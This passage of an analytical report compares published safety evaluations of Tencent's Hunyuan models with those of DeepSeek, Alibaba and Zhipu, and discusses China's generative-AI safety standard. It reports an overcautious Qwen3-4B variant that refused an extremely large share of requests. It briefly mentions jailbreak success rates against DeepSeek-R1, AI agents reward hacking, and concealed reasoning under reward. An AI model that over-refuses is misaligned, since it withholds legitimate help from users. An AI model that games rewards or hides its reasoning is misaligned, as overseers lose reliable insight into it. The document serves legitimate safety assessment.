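| Category | Hunyuan-turbo-latest | Qwen-Max | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of "core socialist values" | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Discrimination | 8.4 | 3.9 | 14.1 |
| Commercial misconduct | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12.4 |
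| Infringement of others' rights | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Mean | 3.9 | 3.6 | 9.3 |

The first category includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information as well as political offences. A fifth category covered services that need especially reliable answers, such as medical advice, but Ying and colleagues did not score it because judging it takes expert knowledge. The test therefore mostly measures content safety, the prevention of illegal, offensive or politically prohibited output.

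On a second set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, the Hunyuan model gave unsafe answers only 1.9% of the time on average, while DeepSeek-V3's rate was 95% to 100% in many categories. Oddly, Hunyuan did better on this set than on the first, although this one was meant to be harder. The adversarial set covers only ten narrower categories, so the mix of subjects may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is a filter around the model that detects suspicious prompts. *S-Eval* (2024) suggests that an outer guardrail may likewise explain a leading safety score in its own tests. Whether the model or a filter stops a harmful answer makes little difference to someone using Tencent's service, but it matters a great deal for judging the training, and a test through the service can't separate the two.

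The tested model was probably a version of Hunyuan-Turbo, a different and older model than TurboS. Ying and colleagues don't name the version behind the "latest" label, which a company can move to a new version at any time. It can't have been the April snapshot, which came a month later.

The result may not carry over to TurboS for another reason. On the ordinary set, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning, gave unsafe answers about 31 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3, averaged across Chinese and English. TurboS sometimes reasons at length too, though mostly on technical problems. DeepSeek's models also did about 22 points worse in English than in Chinese. If Hunyuan models have a similar gap, a low rate of unsafe answers in Chinese would understate the risk for English-speaking users.

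Hunyuan-T1, the model in SafeRBench, is more closely related to TurboS. When Tencent launched T1 in March 2025, it said it had built the model on the TurboS base. Tencent also used T1 to help train TurboS. But the two models went through different post-training, which is the stage where safety training takes place.

T1 scored 55.45 out of 100 overall, seventh of the 19 models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came first with 76.41, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 got 51.42. The test used 1,128 harmful queries, spread evenly over six categories and three levels of severity. Gao and colleagues averaged six measures into a safety awareness score (51.91 for T1) and four into a risk exposure score (41.01), then combined them:

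overall safety = (100 − risk exposure + safety awareness) / 2

T1's overall score of 55.45 is not an unsafe-response rate, so it does not mean that T1 answered 45% of the queries harmfully. Parts of the scoring are also debatable. Longer and denser answers raise the awareness score. The exposure score rises when an answer is practical to carry out, whether or not it is ethical, and when it contains no explicit refusal, so a useful and harmless answer loses points twice. T1's score of 18.85 for the risk of its answers seems more informative than its overall score. This is lower than DeepSeek-R1's 22.89 and slightly higher than the 18.38 of Moonshot's Kimi model, which puts T1 in the middle of the large reasoning models of its time.

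Both of those tests mostly concern ordinary misuse. The main evidence on frontier risk from Hunyuan models comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that runs a risk monitoring platform. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the Hunyuan family's index for biological risk had risen steeply. Concordia scores both what models can do and how safely they behave, so the rise may reflect greater knowledge of biology, weaker safeguards or both. The summary of findings doesn't include a figure for Hunyuan or name the versions behind the trend, so it is unclear from the summary whether TurboS contributed. The finding is also no longer current, as Concordia announced a new quarterly report in May 2026 and a second version of the platform in July in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

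AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* also includes a Tencent model, Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct, which has 80 billion parameters. Its weights are open, so outsiders can run it on their own machines without Tencent's filters. They can't do that with TurboS, and a new test of TurboS through Tencent's service would measure the model and its filters together.

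## How its safety disclosure compares with other Chinese reports

The Hunyuan-TurboS report, published in May 2025, contains no safety results. DeepSeek had done much the same with V3 five months earlier. Later that year DeepSeek published a long safety report on its R1 model, and Zhipu and Alibaba also released safety scores, so the omission now looks worse than it did at the time.

### What was public by May 2025

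Tencent's earlier report, *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), has even less on safety. The team filtered its pre-training text for toxicity and anonymised private data. It writes only that, in fine-tuning, it cares about "data security" and tries to align the model with human values "under most circumstances". The report gives no safety score. The missing score matters more for Hunyuan-Large than for TurboS, because anyone can run Hunyuan-Large without Tencent's filters.

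The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles and training then favours the better ones. V3 judged its own answers by repeated voting. The report doesn't include the principles, and it doesn't list safety among the subjects of its reinforcement learning prompts.

One column in DeepSeek's results is labelled "Safety", and V3 scores 87.0 in it. The score comes from RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, so it measures how well V3 judges answers. A model can recognise a dangerous answer and still write one, as V3 seems to do, given how badly it did on Ying and colleagues' adversarial prompts.

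The table compares what the teams write about post-training and testing. The last row covers the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which came out after the TurboS report.

| Document | Safety training | Safety results | Outside safety testing | Frontier risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunyuan-Large*, November 2024 | One sentence | None | None | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024 | Constitutional AI, principles not given | Only as a judge | None | None |
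| *Hunyuan-TurboS*, May 2025 | Four sentences and one word | None | None | None |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, expanded version | Reward model and its data described | Public and in-house tests | Some scores from an independent platform | None |

Of the three earlier documents, the TurboS report gives the most detail on safety training. It is the only one that mentions a red team or gives the number of safety categories.

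### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek released R1 and its paper in January 2025. It must have added the safety report to the paper later, because the report includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February, and benchmark scores that DeepSeek collected in April. The paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and peer review may have prompted the addition.

DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. In reinforcement learning, every general prompt belongs to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and only the matching reward model scores the answer. A polished but dangerous answer to a safety prompt therefore can't score well by being helpful, as it could under Tencent's six dimensions if they were weighted equally. R1 without a filter refused only 5.6% of DeepSeek's test questions, although this design risks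 producing a model that refuses everything.

R1's safety reward covers the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer, while its helpfulness reward covers only the final answer. This raises the same concern about concealed reasoning as TurboS's reward system, but DeepSeek at least says which reward applies to the reasoning.

For its main in-house test, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled the answers as safe, unsafe or refused, and DeepSeek reports that these labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek tested its own models both alone and with the "risk control system" of its public service. That system checks each user message against a list of keywords. If one matches, the system sends the exchange and 11 safety rules to V3, and V3's review determines whether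 the service withdraws the answer.

In the table, the last column is simply what remains after unsafe answers and refusals.

| Model | Unsafe (%) | Refused (%) | Safe answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 |
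| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 |

Risk control cut R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but raised its refusals by 21.7, so its share of safe answers also fell by five points. Unsafe rates alone would make o1 look slightly safer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although o1 refused half the questions and Claude hardly any.

DeepSeek's comparison has some weaknesses. It treats the figures for other companies' models as including those companies' own filters, so R1 with risk control is the fairer match for Claude and o1. DeepSeek also wrote the questions. On its test, R1 without risk control gave unsafe answers 7.6 points more often than V3, while Ying and colleagues found a gap of about 31 points. The two tests used different questions and judges, so both figures could be right, but the discrepancy is a good reason to want outside tests as well.

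DeepSeek also reports six public safety benchmarks, and took the scores for four of them from an outside source, Stanford University's HELM testing platform. R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with risk control and 85.9 without. The whole drop comes from HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek attributes the low score mainly to copyright, because R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. Reproducing lyrics is much less serious than explaining how to make a bomb, but the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

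DeepSeek warns that a user who bypasses R1's safeguards could obtain workable plans for making explosives, and that others could remove the safeguards by further training. But none of the five parts of its safety report is a test for loss of control or for help with biological weapons.

### Why the model and the service need separate scores

The gap between the R1 model and DeepSeek's service is much wider under jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek combined its questions with 2,232 of these prompts. R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. With risk control, the rate was 4.3%, because the service refused 87.3% of the requests.

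Someone using DeepSeek's own service is exposed to the 4.3% rate, but a company that downloads R1 and runs it without a filter is exposed to the 85.9% rate. This is why DeepSeek advises developers to add a filtering system like its own.

The Hunyuan team doesn't make this distinction. Tencent offers TurboS only as a service, so the rate for the model alone would mainly help readers judge the safety training. That rate also matters to users of Hy3, because Tencent has released its weights.

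### What Zhipu and Alibaba published in 2025

*GLM-4.5* (August 2025), a report from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), includes a short safety evaluation using SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The model scored 89.87, close to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (89.71) and Kimi K2 (90.48), from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Zhipu admits that GLM-4.5 has room for improvement on unfairness and bias. The five category scores it discusses are all above the overall score, so the other two categories, offensiveness and bias, must lower it. If the overall score is a plain average of the seven categories, those two average about 80.

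Multiple choice is a weak test of safety. A model that can pick the safest of several options may still write something harmful when a user asks for it, and the test includes no attempts to trick the model. But Zhipu's result is still more informative than Tencent's list of training measures, because other developers can run the same questions and compare results.

Alibaba's Qwen team took a different approach, publishing the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) in the same month as the TurboS report and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on models that detect unsafe text, in October. The team used one of these detectors as a reward to make a small model, Qwen3-4B, safer. Rewarding safety alone made the model almost perfectly safe, but it refused an extremely large share of requests. A second version of the reward, which also penalised excessive refusals, raised the safety rate from about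 60% to over 97%, as measured by WildGuard, a separate safety classifier.

When Alibaba reported the improvement, it also disclosed that a model it had already released was safe only about 60% of the time on these prompts. The main Qwen3 report does not include this result. Tencent could in principle also publish safety results somewhere other than in a report on a model's architecture and training.

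### What the Chinese standard requires

China issued a national safety standard for generative AI services on 25 April 2025, about a month before the TurboS report. The responsible committee put the text online only on 30 June, and the standard took effect on 1 November. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

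The standard lists 31 risks in five classes:

| Class | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Violating others' rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
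| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two classes and at least 20 for each of the others. Under the assessment method, people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and so does software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

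The standard tests whether a model refuses too little or too much. Testers ask it at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also ask at least 300 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might otherwise block altogether.

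The standard also separates the model from the service. Its 90% requirement applies to model-generated content, which it defines as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A separate chapter covers filters on users' input. On DeepSeek's own test, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, well above the 10% the standard would allow. This doesn't show that R1 would fail the official test, because DeepSeek's questions may be harder.

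Like parts of the standard, the TurboS safety passages cover categories of risk, classification models that pick out risky data, and refusals. Tencent may have designed its safety work with the regulator's tests in mind, since the committee had published a forerunner to the standard in February 2024 and a draft in May 2024. But the report doesn't cite the standard, and developers elsewhere use the same techniques. The standard's listed drafters include DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud but not Tencent.

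The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons or loss of human control, so a service could pass every test without anyone assessing its frontier risk. CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

### What Tencent has promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, reportedly including Tencent, also signed voluntary industry commitments that cover safety testing and transparency. The Hunyuan-TurboS Technical Report doesn't mention these either.

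Tencent's *Responsible AI Principles*, an undated page of five principles, describes a system for finding and handling risks during research, deployment and operation. The page mentions "safety red lines" but doesn't define them, so an outsider can't tell whether a model has crossed one. Tencent promises to explain its models' limitations to users but does not promise to publish test results. The TurboS report is consistent with these principles, as almost any report would be.

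### Safety documentation in 2026

By autumn 2026, Chinese developers were publicly addressing risks that the 2025 reports barely discussed. Concordia AI's newsletter covered three cases: Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's work against reward hacking by AI agents, and limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In September the newsletter also reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, neither of which is on the 2025 standard's list.

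Concordia AI found in its assessment for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

Tencent's documentation still seems to concentrate on capability. A staff member posted an automated extract of the model card's scores on the page for Tencent's *Hy3* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The extract covers eight benchmarks, mostly of coding, agent work and expert knowledge, and none is mainly about safety. However, an extract of scores would leave out any written discussion of safety. Tencent's later statement about Hy4's biological capabilities goes further than anything in the TurboS report, but it is hard to check because it lacks test details.

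Outside graders have not supplied the missing safety information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies but not Tencent. The institute chose companies based on their models' positions on the Arena leaderboard in April 2026, their continued investment and their region, so leaving Tencent out wasn't a judgment of its safety.

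Of the three Chinese companies in the index, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- and DeepSeek received an F. All three got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and independent testing before release. DeepSeek's report on R1 was mostly about content safety in an older model, which may be why it did little for the company's grade. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

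### A weakness or a convention?

The case against Tencent is that only the company and the regulator can check its work. The standard supports a system in which companies file their services with the authorities. It requires them to tell users about a service's limitations and summarize its models, but it doesn't require them to disclose test results to users. Customers, particularly those outside China, therefore have little information for judging a service's safety. The Future of Life Institute urges the Chinese companies it graded to publish full safety frameworks, and describes leaving the matter of highly advanced AI entirely to government as "complete passivity".

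On the other reading, engineering papers leave out safety tests by convention, because those tests are meant for the regulator. Alibaba published its safety work separately from the main Qwen3 report, which fits the idea that such papers are about engineering. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice when the evidence comes from public documents.

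Convention seems a good explanation for the safety information the Hunyuan team left out in May 2025, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving it out now. DeepSeek works under the same regulator and published an 85.9% unsafe rate for its own model, so Chinese rules evidently don't prevent that kind of openness. The regulator's tests also can't replace public evidence on frontier risk if they don't cover that risk.

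If Tencent tests its models as the standard prescribes, it already has a safe-answer rate and two refusal rates for each model, and it could publish them.
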